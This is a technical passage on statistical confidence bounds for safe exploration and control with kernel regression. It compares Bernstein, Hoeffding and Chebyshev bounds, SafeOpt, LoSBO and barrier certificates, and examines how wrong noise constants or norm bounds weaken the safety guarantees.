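The learner acts only when μ(x) − η(x) is at least the limit. If it acts and the true value f(x) is below the limit, then f(x) < μ(x) − η(x), so the prediction was too high by more than η(x). If the bound covers the chosen input, this happens with probability at most δ, whatever f is.

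A prediction that is too low can only make the learner reject a safe setting, so the noise term needs just a one-sided bound. This replaces L = ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ) in the exponential inequalities and leaves the exploration term B·σ̃(x) unchanged.

### How many measurements a decision takes

Suppose a learner measures one setting repeatedly and the average reading is 0.2 above the safety limit. The noise has limit m = 1 and standard deviation τ = 0.2, and δ = 0.001. If we ignore regularisation, the prediction equals the average reading and there is no exploration term, so the learner may act once the noise width is at most 0.2. The table shows how many measurements this takes.

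| Bound | Two-sided | One-sided | One-sided, with a check after each of 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, best λ | 37 | 33 | 66 |
| Bernstein, exact root | 41 | 37 | 74 |
| Hoeffding | 381 | 346 | 691 |
| Chebyshev (one-sided: Cantelli) | 1,000 | 999 | Not within 1,000 |

Hoeffding's count is 2·ln(1/δ)/0.2², rounded up. For Bernstein's exact root, n must satisfy

n·0.2²/(2τ² + (2/3)·m·0.2) ≥ ln(1/δ).

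The worst-case bound never permits the action, because its width stays at 1 however often the learner measures.

The last column is for a learner that checks after every reading and acts as soon as it can. It must divide δ by the number of possible checks, here 1,000. This doubles ln(1/δ), which doubles the counts for Bernstein's exact root and Hoeffding's inequality.

The counts assume that the average reading is 0.2 above the limit. If the true margin is 0.2, the average falls short of it about half the time. To certify such a setting with probability 90%, the learner needs about 49 measurements with Bernstein's exact root, 395 with Hoeffding's inequality and 1,082 with Cantelli's. Bernstein's advantage also depends on the margin. At an observed margin of 0.1, the one-sided counts are 102 for Bernstein's inequality and 1,382 for Hoeffding's, and at 0.4 they are 15 and 87.

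With positive weights, only readings that are too high can cause a wrong decision, so one-sided bounds can exploit asymmetric noise. If a sensor can read at most 0.1 too high and at most 0.9 too low, the noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.3. We can then use Bernstein's inequality to permit the action after 34 measurements, compared with 52 if the two limits are swapped.

A learner could also treat the average as exactly normal and use a width of 3.09 standard deviations, much like practitioners who set it to two or three. It would then act after ten measurements. But the noise could be +1 in about 4% of readings and −0.04 otherwise, which fits the same m and τ. If the true value is just below the limit, ten such readings pass the check with probability 0.56%, more than five times the allowed 0.1%. Hoeffding's inequality would have required 336 more measurements but kept the risk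 below δ.

### Growing a safe set

In controller tuning, the learner also decides which setting to try next. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, the best-known method for this, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). They proved that it converges to the best setting a learner can reach under the safety constraint, and tested it on movie recommendations and spinal cord stimulation. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2016) extended it to several constraints so that engineers can tune real robots.

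The method needs at least one setting that the user knows to be safe. Before any measurement, the prediction is 0 and the width is B, so the lower end of the interval is −B everywhere and no setting passes the check. For a robot arm that has to avoid an obstacle, this setting may be a controller that barely moves the arm.

Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2023) describe the scheme in *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm*. In each round, the learner computes an interval for every candidate setting and intersects it with all earlier intervals for that setting. It then adds a candidate to the safe set if, for some setting already in the set, the lower end of its interval stays above the safety limit after subtracting the largest possible change in f between the two settings. That change is the distance between them times a known bound on the slope of f (its Lipschitz constant).

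Next, the learner marks two kinds of settings within the safe set. Potential maximisers could still be the best setting, and potential expanders could enlarge the safe set if their true values were at the upper ends of their confidence intervals. The learner then runs the plant at the marked setting with the widest interval.

The upper ends only steer the search, so an error there wastes measurements but doesn't endanger the plant.

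The norm bound B also limits how far the safe set can grow in one step. With the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²), B = 5, a safety limit of 0 and a starting setting where f = 1, the learner could certify only settings within a distance of 0.14, even if it knew the starting value exactly, because f could fall below zero beyond that.

If 100 noisy readings at the start average 1 (with m = 1, τ = 0.2 and δ = 0.001 as before), the distance is 0.13 with Bernstein's inequality, 0.09 with Hoeffding's and 0.05 with Cantelli's. One noise bound covers all the other settings here, because the noise term at each is the same sum multiplied by the kernel value.

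A loose bound can therefore slow the search, and it can also permanently keep the learner from reaching the best setting. This happens when the learner can reach that setting only through settings with a small safety margin, and the bound is too loose to certify them as safe.

### What must hold for the whole run

The safety of a complete run follows by induction. The starting settings are safe by assumption, and each setting that joins the safe set is also safe if the learner has the right slope limit and every lower end is correct. For this argument, the lower ends must all be correct together, at every candidate setting, for every constraint and in every round, even though the learner chose its inputs from earlier readings.

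A guarantee for each step is much weaker than one for all steps together. Molodchyk and colleagues prove that the setting chosen in a given step is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, assuming a uniform bound. Over 100 steps at δ = 0.001, this allows up to a 10% chance of at least one violation.

Baumann and colleagues claim safety for the whole run, but their proof has the kind of gap described for uniform bounds. Their noise bound holds for one setting, one constraint and one round, while the theorem needs it to hold for all settings, constraints and rounds at once. Because the set of candidate settings is finite, the learner can close the gap by dividing δ by the number of settings times the number of constraints. It doesn't need to divide by the number of rounds as well, because the proof can replace Markov's inequality with Ville's, which covers every round.

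Their predictor, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, also handles adaptive inputs better than kernel ridge regression does. It averages nearby readings, weighted by how close they are to x. Before normalization, a reading's weight depends only on x and on where the learner took the reading, so later inputs can't change it, whereas in kernel ridge regression every new input changes all the weights.

For 100 readings taken at x itself, with sub-Gaussian noise and δ = 0.001, the noise width before the rounding up in the proof is only 11% larger than Hoeffding's for a fixed design. But the estimator's exploration error is the slope limit times the neighbourhood's radius, so it shrinks only if the learner makes the neighbourhood smaller.

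Because the learner intersects each interval with the earlier ones, a lower end that is too high in one round stays too high, and the safe set never shrinks. The learner may therefore return to a dangerous setting even after later readings have contradicted the interval. If two intervals for the same setting do not overlap, the learner knows that a bound has failed.

### A run with a fallback

Molodchyk and colleagues use a simpler scheme. In each step, their learner picks the setting with the highest optimistic estimate of performance among those that pass the safety check. If none passes, it returns to the known safe setting.

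The test function is f(x) = 0.01x³ − 0.2x² + 0.2x on the interval from −5 to 5, with normal noise of standard deviation 1. The learner must keep f above −5.168, a condition that holds on about 92% of the interval. It starts from the safe setting x = 5 and takes 100 steps per run, with δ = 0.001.

With the fixed-weight bound, the safe set reached its final size after about 20 steps. With Abbasi-Yadkori's self-normalised bound, the safe set grew more slowly and stayed smaller, and total regret after 100 steps was 102% higher. With the bound of Fiedler and colleagues, whose factor grows like √n, regret was 199% higher.

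Part of this advantage comes from the fixed-weight bound's weaker guarantee. Unlike the other two bounds, it doesn't cover inputs chosen based on earlier readings, which is how the learner chose them here. The paper measures regret and the size of the safe set but doesn't count safety violations, so it doesn't show whether the faster exploration put any run at risk.

### Control with a safety constraint

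A controller in operation faces a different choice. The state x is given, and the controller chooses an input u. Teutsch and colleagues test their bounds on such a problem, a benchmark from Lahr and colleagues. The next state is

0.5x + u − 1 + f(x),

where the controller doesn't know f(x) = exp(−x²)·sin(10x). The next state must be at least 0.05x, and u must lie between −2.05 and 2.05. Among the inputs that satisfy both conditions, the controller picks the one that minimises the sum of the squared next state and u². Since it does not know f(x), it replaces it in the constraint by μ(x) − η(x).

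The largest allowed input, u = 2.05, gives the most room. A certified input therefore exists exactly when

η(x) ≤ 1.05 + 0.45x + μ(x).

Teutsch and colleagues define the success rate as the share of 1,000 test states between −2 and 2 for which this holds. Every state would pass if f were known exactly. But at x ≈ −0.16 the room is only 0.004, so no realistic bound certifies that state. If the prediction were exact and the width the same everywhere, about 98% of the states would pass with a width of 0.1, about 83% with 0.3 and about 51% with 1.0. None would pass with a width above 2.1.

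The width also raises the cost at states where the controller can find an allowed input. At x = 1, with f known exactly, the best allowed input is 0.75 and the cost is 0.57. With a width of 0.5, the input rises to 1.25 and the cost to 1.87.

Under sub-Gaussian noise with δ = 0.001, Abbasi-Yadkori's bound gave the lowest success rate. Fiedler and colleagues' bound was ahead of Theorem 3.2 by less than 1.1% when data were scarce, but Theorem 3.2 was ahead when data were plentiful and had the lowest costs after 1,000 measurements.

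The second test uses chi-squared noise with a standard deviation of only 0.014. With the sub-exponential bound, the success rate was above zero from the start and reached 71.6% after 1,000 measurements. With the truncation bound of Proposition 3.5, the success rate fell to 0% after 50 measurements. The uniform Chebyshev bound and the truncation bound of Chowdhury and Gopalan certified no states.

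The sub-exponential bound's 71.6% corresponds to a constant width of about 0.45, more than 30 times the standard deviation of the noise. The paper overstates the noise parameter, which may account for part of this width.

The zeros occur because the controller didn't cut its interval off at −B. With the paper's norm bound B = 1, f(x) can't be below −1. Substituting −1 for f(x) in the constraint shows that u = 2.05 is safe for every state above −0.11, which is 53% of the test states. With the cutoff, the controller would have reached this rate with any of the bounds, even without data.

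However, B = 1 is too small for this function. The squared norm of f is at least the integral of f² divided by the integral of the kernel, which is 0.627/0.125 ≈ 5, so the norm is at least 2.2. All the compared bounds use this wrong B, and it probably affects the success rates most when there are few measurements. At a state far from all data, the weights are almost zero, so the lower end of the interval is close to −B. With a correct B, the lower end would be too low to certify such a state.

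The success rate alone also can't reveal an invalid bound, because it counts the states for which the controller finds an input that passes its safety check, not how often that input violates the constraint. For example, a controller with η = 0 would have a success rate close to 100%.

### Which guarantee the controller needs

The guarantee in this experiment depends on how the learner collected its data. When comparing widths, Teutsch and colleagues drew the inputs uniformly at random, so the design was fixed. They do not say how they chose the inputs for the control experiments. The fixed-weight theorem applies if they drew them in the same way, but not if the measurements came from states that the controller visited, because those inputs depended on earlier noise.

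With data from a fixed design, a single decision at a given state needs only a pointwise bound. Because f depends on the state and not on u, the controller can't choose where to evaluate f, so it can't favour states where noise has pushed the prediction up. For 1,000 evenly spread inputs and ρ = 0.1, the pointwise Chebyshev width in the chi-squared experiment is about 0.14, which is narrow enough to certify about 97% of the states. So in this experiment, Chebyshev's bound is useless because it is required to hold uniformly, not because of the heavy-tailed inequality itself.

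From the second step on, the pointwise bound is no longer enough, because the controller computed its first input from the noisy data and that input determined its current state. The controller needs a uniform bound, or new measurements that are independent of how it reached that state.

### Barrier certificates

The constraint in the control benchmark concerns only the next state. Reed and colleagues want to know whether a system stays safe for N steps. Their system moves from x to f(x) + v, where v is bounded random noise and f is unknown. They use a barrier function, a function Φ of the state that works like an alarm level. It must meet four conditions:

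- Φ is never negative.
- Φ is at least 1 at every unsafe state.
- Φ is at most p at every starting state.
- From any safe state x, the average of Φ after one step is at most Φ(x) + q.

Imagine stopping the system as soon as it leaves the safe set. The average of Φ after N steps is then at most p + Nq. Every run that has left the safe set has Φ ≥ 1, and all others have Φ ≥ 0, so the probability of leaving is at most p + Nq. The system therefore stays safe for N steps with probability at least

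1 − (p + Nq).

The last of the four conditions involves f, so checking it requires the error bound. Reed and colleagues divide the safe set into small regions and require the condition to hold in each region for every value between the lower and upper ends of the interval around the prediction. Both sides of the interval matter here because the system may be unsafe in either direction. A wider interval includes worse movements and forces q up.

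One of their two test systems is an inverted pendulum with a fixed controller. They divided its safe set into 1,600 regions and fitted f to 600 measurements using a kernel that contains a trained neural network. The other system is linear, with four state variables, and its state shrinks at every step. The table lists the certified probabilities of staying safe for one step. The deterministic bounds hold with certainty if the norm bound is correct.

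| Bound | Pendulum | Time to compute | Linear system | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic, δ = 0.05 | 0.999 | 136 s | 0.999 | 451 s |
| Deterministic, Reed and colleagues | 0.923 | 147 s | 0.827 | 2,880 s |
| Deterministic, earlier bound | 0.499 | 2,979 s | 0.749 | 13,233 s |

The earlier deterministic bound, by Hashimoto and colleagues, requires ρ to equal the noise limit. (For the pendulum, its entry should be 0.501 by the formula, since q is 0.499.)

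The differences grow with the number of steps because the formula multiplies q by N. For ten steps, the pendulum's guarantee is 0.999 with the probabilistic bound, 0.23 with the deterministic bound of Reed and colleagues, and zero with the earlier bound. The deterministic bound gives no guarantee from 13 steps on, and the two self-normalised bounds they also tried give none after three steps. The pendulum is the same in every case, so the differences come only from the widths of the bounds.

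### What the 95% covers

Reed and colleagues attach 95% confidence to the certificates in the first row. This figure comes from δ = 0.05 in their pointwise Theorem 1, which they extend to regions through the corollary that does not make it uniform. The barrier, however, requires correct intervals at all states in all 1,600 regions at once, for both the pendulum's angle and its angular velocity. The 95% does not cover this event, so nobody has established a confidence level for the 0.999.

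A union bound over one state per region and both outputs would raise L from 3.7 to 11.8 and widen the noise part of the interval by 79%. Covering the states in between would widen it further. Reed and colleagues could use the smaller of the repaired width and the deterministic width in each region. The certified one-step probability should then lie between 0.923 and 0.999.

The probabilistic certificate may have another problem. Reed and colleagues trained the neural network in the kernel on 50,000 measurements, and they describe the measurements used for prediction as a small subset of the data. If those 600 measurements were among the 50,000, the kernel depends on their noise, and so do the weights that Hoeffding's inequality treats as constants. Using separate measurements for training and prediction would avoid this. The data collection doesn't create such a dependence, because they started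 the system at uniformly distributed states and recorded one step from each.

Even if the 95% were valid, the two probabilities in the certificate would describe different risks. The 5% is the chance that the data are misleading, and the 0.1% is the chance that a correctly modelled pendulum leaves the safe set. Before data collection, the guarantee for one step is therefore 0.95 × 0.999 ≈ 0.949, not much better than the deterministic 0.923. For ten steps, the corresponding values are 0.949 and 0.23.

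The 5% failure probability allowed for the confidence bounds accounts for almost all of the remaining risk. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 would widen the noise part of a pointwise interval by 44%. If the barrier still reached 0.999 with the wider intervals, the guarantee would rise to about 0.998.

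## What happens when the assumed constants are wrong?

The bounds so far assume a noise limit m, a standard deviation τ or pair (ν, α), a norm bound B, a kernel, and independent noise. Overstating the noise or B only widens the bound. Understating either means the bound is no longer guaranteed at level δ, and how much the guarantee weakens depends on the inequality used to derive the bound.

### Noise twice as large as assumed

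Suppose the user sets a noise constant to c times its true value, with c below 1. The width then shrinks by a factor of c. Inserting this smaller width and the true constant into the tail inequality gives the bound on the failure probability that still holds. The table shows this bound for a nominal δ of 0.001.

| Bound | Guaranteed failure probability | Constant 10% too small | 25% too small | 50% too small |
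|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 2(δ/2)^(c²) | 0.004 | 0.028 | 0.30 |
| Sub-exponential, exponential branch | 2(δ/2)^c | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.045 |
| Chebyshev | δ/c² | 0.0012 | 0.0018 | 0.004 |

The error in the assumed constant is squared in the exponent of Hoeffding's inequality, whereas in Chebyshev's it only divides δ. The 0.30 is an upper bound on the failure rate, and the actual rate is lower. For noise that is always +m or −m, with many small weights, the bound fails in about 5% of data sets when computed from m/2, compared with about 0.01% when computed from the correct limit, m.

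Chebyshev's bound tolerates the error because it is very wide. A user who doubts the noise limit can instead double it, which gives Hoeffding's bound a width of 7.8·m‖h‖₂. This is still narrower than Chebyshev's 31.6·τ‖h‖₂ when τ is more than a quarter of m.

In Bernstein's bound, underestimating the noise constant τ can matter more than underestimating the noise limit m. For example, with 100 equal weights, τ = m/5 and the better choice of λ, assuming half the true m raises the guaranteed failure probability from 0.001 to 0.004, while assuming half the true τ raises it to 0.06. The noise limit would matter more if a few weights were dominant.

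An assumed noise limit that is too small can also be detected from the data. If two readings at one input are 3 and 5 and the user assumes a limit of m = 0.5, no true value lies within 0.5 of both. If the noise is uniform with a true limit of 1, ten readings at one input contradict a limit of 0.5 in this way with probability 99%. The optimization problem that defines the optimal intervals of Scharnhorst and colleagues then has no solution, whereas Hoeffding's formula still returns a width.

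### Where the noise constants come from

A noise limit usually comes from the hardware or from a filter that rejects outliers. Data can support such a limit but cannot prove it. If 1,000 recorded noise values all stay below some level, then with 99.9% confidence, a new value exceeds that level with probability at most 0.69%. That still allows about a 50% chance of at least one larger value in the next 100 readings.

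The pair (ν, α) normally comes from a named noise distribution, such as chi-squared, or from known values of m and τ. Estimating the pair directly is hard because rare large values dominate the average of exp(λε) when λ is near 1/α.

The standard deviation is easier to estimate, but using the sample value alone is not safe. If the noise is zero in 96% of readings and +m or −m in the rest, there is a 13% chance that 50 readings are all zero, which makes the sample standard deviation zero.

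Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove how much to add. For n independent values between 0 and 1, let V be the sample variance. Replacing one value by another lowers nV by at most 1, and the squares of these possible reductions add up to at most n/(n − 1) times nV. A known inequality for such "self-bounding" quantities then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

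true standard deviation ≤ √V + √(2·ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)).

They insert this limit into a one-sided Bernstein-type bound, √(2·variance·ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n), and give each of the two statements a failure probability of δ/2. The result is the empirical Bernstein bound from the earlier comparison: the true mean exceeds the sample average by at most

√(2VL/n) + 7L/(3(n − 1)).

The 7/3 in the last term is the sum of 1/3, the usual allowance for large values, and 2, which is added because the variance is estimated. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls this addition relatively small and mentions a later improvement that replaces n − 1 with n when there are at least five values.

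For noise between −m and m, the upper limit on τ is the sample standard deviation plus an allowance of 2m√(2·ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)), which is small only when n is large. With m = 1, a sample standard deviation of 0.2 and δ = 0.001, the limit is 0.95 after 100 repeated readings, 0.43 after 1,000 and 0.27 after 10,000. The limit after 100 readings hardly improves on τ ≤ m, which the user knew without any data.

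### Estimating the variance from the fit

*Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (Durand, Maillard and Pineau, 2017) bounds the noise level σ without repeated readings, using the average squared residual of the kernel fit. This is a biased measure of the noise, because the fit follows part of the noise and misses part of f. The paper's theorem corrects for both effects and gives upper and lower bounds on σ that hold at all times, even if the learner chooses its own inputs.

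The learner then sets ρ = σ₊/C, where σ₊ is the current upper limit and C is an upper bound on the norm. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, for all inputs and times,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ C·(1 + √(2·ln(1/δ) + D))·σ(x),

where D is the log-determinant from the self-normalised bound, computed with the lower limit on the noise.

The method assumes a condition on the shape of the noise instead of a known variance. The noise must be sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ², and the average of exp(λε²) must be at most its value for normal noise with variance σ², for both positive and negative λ. Near λ = 0, this forces the variance to equal the proxy, so the noise must be strictly sub-Gaussian. This excludes noise with rare spikes, for which Bernstein's inequality is most useful.

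The method also needs data before it can give a finite bound. With ρ = 1, a total failure probability of 0.001 and no prior limit on the noise, σ₊ stays infinite for roughly the first 115 readings, even if the learner takes all of them at one input. The method still relies on C, the same norm bound that every other method assumes.

### Sampling from a noise model

The scenario-programming method that Tokmak and colleagues published in December 2025 replaces the noise constants with a simulator. In round t, the learner draws noise values from a noise model and uses the largest absolute value as the bound on that round's real noise. The method needs 71 draws in the first round and 158 in the hundredth for one measured quantity, a violation probability of 0.1 and 99.9% confidence over the draws. The simulated noise may have heavy tails, and its size may depend on the input.

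The error bound contains the length of the vector of limits, multiplied by σ(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument used earlier, the noise factor grows like √n. The paper doesn't prove that its algorithm always finishes in finite time, but in a simulated robot-arm task of 200 rounds the factor grew slowly enough and no experiment was unsafe.

In the main test of the new method, the noise at setting a is |a|/5 times a Student-t variable with ten degrees of freedom, which has finite variance but is not sub-exponential. The new method stayed safe, while a standard algorithm with a sub-Gaussian bound made unsafe trials. But the standard algorithm used a noise parameter of R = 0.00001. At a = 0.5 the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.11, which is about 11,000 times R. The test therefore shows the effect of grossly understating the noise level and gives little evidence about heavy tails.

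The safety proof also has a gap. The theorem limits the chance that the noise exceeds its limit in each round separately, but the proof uses all the limits together. With the settings above, the probability that at least one of 200 noise values exceeds its limit is about 74%. This may do little harm in long runs, because the bound only requires the sum of the squared limits to exceed the sum of the squared noise values. Still, the published argument does not establish the claimed 90% for a whole run. Users also need a correct noise model, and the paper leaves learning one from data to future work.

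### The norm bound depends on the kernel

An error in B affects only the exploration term. In the example with 99 readings at one input, doubling the true norm from 5 to 10 raises the largest possible exploration error there from 0.05 to 0.10, and the allowance for noise may well cover the difference. At the unmeasured input x′, the largest possible exploration error rises from 3.0 to 6.0. Lowering δ does not correct for this, because the exploration term does not depend on δ.

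For common kernels the norm has an explicit formula. If F and κ are the Fourier transforms of f and of the kernel,

‖f‖² = (1/2π) ∫ |F(ω)|²/κ(ω) dω.

The integral penalises fast oscillations by an amount that depends on the kernel's length scale, the distance over which its values fall off. The function exp(−x²)·sin(10x) from the control benchmark has norm 2.4 at the benchmark's length scale of 0.07, 3.2 at 0.28, 97 at 0.57 and 5 × 10¹⁰ at 1. At length scales of 1.41 and above, the norm is infinite and no B is correct. A user therefore needs to fix the kernel before choosing B, and a small change of kernel can invalidate a B that was safe.

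This calculation requires the formula for f, which a learner doesn't have. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, review the known expressions for the norm and find none that turns realistic prior knowledge into a number. Methods based on function values at finitely many inputs need noise-free values and yield lower bounds on the norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about typical engineering knowledge.

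Lahr and colleagues note that, in practice, users choose the kernel by cross-validation and estimate B from data. Choosing the kernel with the same readings used for the fit makes the weights depend on the noise, which is also a drawback of the neural-network kernel of Reed and colleagues.

### Safe tuning with wrong constants

Fiedler and colleagues measured what such errors do to SafeOpt. They first tested the common practice of multiplying σ(x) by 2, without any optimisation, on 100 random functions of norm 10 with 10,000 data sets each. On average, the function left the interval at one or more inputs in 27% of data sets, and this rate varied greatly between functions.

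They then ran the algorithms 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. The runs with a proven factor used Abbasi-Yadkori's bound with δ = 0.01. LoSBO is their own alternative. All figures are percentages, and a final performance of 100 means the algorithm reached the optimum.

| Setting | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
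| Constant factor 2 | 1.9 | 3.95 | 28.6 | 88.8 |
| Proven factor, B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.2 | 0.86 | 13.4 | 88.8 |
| Proven factor, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4 | 0 | 0 | 82.5 |
| Proven factor, B = 20 (too large) | 68.3 | 0 | 0 | 76.7 |
| LoSBO | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 90.9 |

With B = 2.5, the average failure rate is below the allowed 1%, but the guarantee applies to each function separately, and on one function 1,338 of 10,000 runs were unsafe. Overstating B is safe, but with B = 20 two thirds of the runs never began to explore. Even with the correct B, 30% never did.

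A wrong kernel length scale was similarly harmful. When it was four times too long, 12.57% of all runs were unsafe. The paper reports 943 unsafe runs of 10,000 for the worst function, which cannot be right, because the worst function can't fail less often than the average. Using a squared exponential kernel for functions from a Matérn space made almost no difference when the length scale was right.

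### Safety from a slope limit

LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation) removes B and the fit from the safety check. It needs a limit E on the noise and a limit Λ on the slope of f. After a reading y at setting x, it adds every setting x′ with

y − E − Λ·|x − x′| ≥ the safety limit.

The noise is at most E, so f(x) is at least y − E, and f can fall by at most Λ per unit of distance. Every setting in the safe set is therefore certain to be safe. The kernel fit only determines which safe setting to try next, so users can tune its constants freely.

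LoSBO also assumes less about f. With the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²), a norm bound B implies a slope limit of √2·B, while a slope limit implies no norm bound. Engineers can often relate a slope to the known sensitivity of a plant. Fiedler and colleagues used twice the true noise limit and a slightly overstated slope in their tests, so the zero in the table does not cover the case where either is too small. If the noise is uniform and the assumed limit E is half the true one, one reading in four gives a lower bound on f that is too high. The safe set never shrinks, so any points wrongly added stay in it. Estimating the slope from data would require trials, which must themselves be safe.

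Averaging does not help LoSBO, because it uses each reading separately. In the earlier example, f = 1 at the start, the safety limit is 0, B = 5, m = 1 and τ = 0.2. If the noise is bell-shaped, the largest of 100 readings is typically about 1.5, which gives a lower bound of 0.5. With a slope limit of √2·5 ≈ 7.1, LoSBO certifies settings within a distance of 0.07, compared with 0.13 for Bernstein's inequality with a correct B. An engineer who knows a smaller slope limit could certify settings farther away. There is also no proof that LoSBO finds the best reachable setting.

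### Estimating B from data

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) estimate B during the run. They generate random functions that agree with the readings up to noise, compute their norms, discard a few of the largest and take the largest remaining norm as B. A neural network also sets a lower limit on the estimate, but the guarantee does not depend on this limit. With at least 89 random functions, they can state with 99.9% confidence that the estimate exceeds the true norm with probability at least 90%. They used the method to tune a real inverted pendulum.

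The guarantee assumes that the norm of f and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution, but f is a fixed function. The user also chooses the distribution by setting the range of the random coefficients, so this range partly replaces B. In one of the paper's examples, the random functions have a typical norm of about 13 before the data constrain them, while the true function has norm 5. This overestimate is safe, but the method does not rule out an underestimate.

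*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) also estimated the norm separately in small regions, where it may be smaller. This can help with Matérn kernels, but it does not lower the true norm for the squared exponential kernel, because functions in that kernel's space are analytic and have the same norm on a small interval as on the whole line.

Csáji and Horváth bound the norm of band-limited functions, which contain no frequencies above a known limit. The squared norm of such a function is the integral of f², which a learner can estimate by averaging f(xᵢ)²/p(xᵢ) over random inputs with known density p. The concentration inequality requires a known constant q with f(x)² ≤ q·p(x) everywhere. Integrating both sides gives ‖f‖² ≤ q, so the learner has a norm bound before taking any data, and the data only tighten it.

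### Noise values that depend on each other

Dependence between noise values is harder to notice than a wrong limit. Proposition 3.3 of Teutsch and colleagues covers it for sub-Gaussian noise. It describes the noise by a matrix C, whose off-diagonal entries express the dependence, and replaces R‖h‖₂ with √(hᵀCh). For one input this gives

|S| ≤ √(2L)·√(hᵀCh).

If C is unknown, any larger matrix keeps the bound valid.

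Even small correlations in the noise can make a bound that assumes independence fail far more often than δ. With 100 equal weights and normal noise, a correlation of 0.1 between every two noise values raises the standard deviation of the noise term from 0.1R to 0.33R. For δ = 0.001, the bound then fails in 24% of data sets. At a correlation of 0.01 it still fails in 0.6%. More readings increase the failure rate. At a correlation of 0.1, for example, the true standard deviation never falls below √0.1·R ≈ 0.32R, while the bound keeps shrinking.

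Correlation that fades with time is less harmful. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.8 and it decays geometrically, the correct bound for 100 readings is about three times as wide as the bound for independent readings, and it shrinks at the usual rate as more readings are added.

Teutsch and colleagues remark that their other bounds adapt in the same way. This is straightforward for Chebyshev's inequality, since hᵀCh is the variance of the noise term if C is the covariance matrix. For bounded noise, knowing the limit m and the correlations is not enough, because Hoeffding's argument needs a bound on the average of exp(λS), which depends on the joint distribution of the noise values.

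### Can users rely on B?

Fiedler and colleagues argue that an algorithm for hard safety requirements should not depend on a norm bound B. Users cannot derive B, judge which value would be cautious, or try out values beforehand, since the first trial must already be safe. On this view, even a guarantee at δ = 0.001 depends on a guessed value of B.

The opposing view is that stated assumptions are better because readers can criticize them, whereas the assumptions behind a constant factor of 2 are hidden. Teutsch and colleagues point out that a user who is unsure of a noise parameter can insert an upper bound and keep the guarantee. Data can also reveal a wrong constant. Reed and colleagues compute a quantity c, a lower estimate of the squared norm that the readings require. If c exceeds B², then either the norm bound B or the noise limit is wrong.

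The second view is convincing for noise constants. A user can record noise on a test bench, and doubling m at most doubles the noise part of the width. A shared offset is still an exception. The objection is stronger for B. Data can refute but never confirm a value of B, because f may vary between the measured inputs, and the refutation may come only after an unsafe trial. Choosing a large B to be cautious also has drawbacks, as the runs with B = 20 showed.
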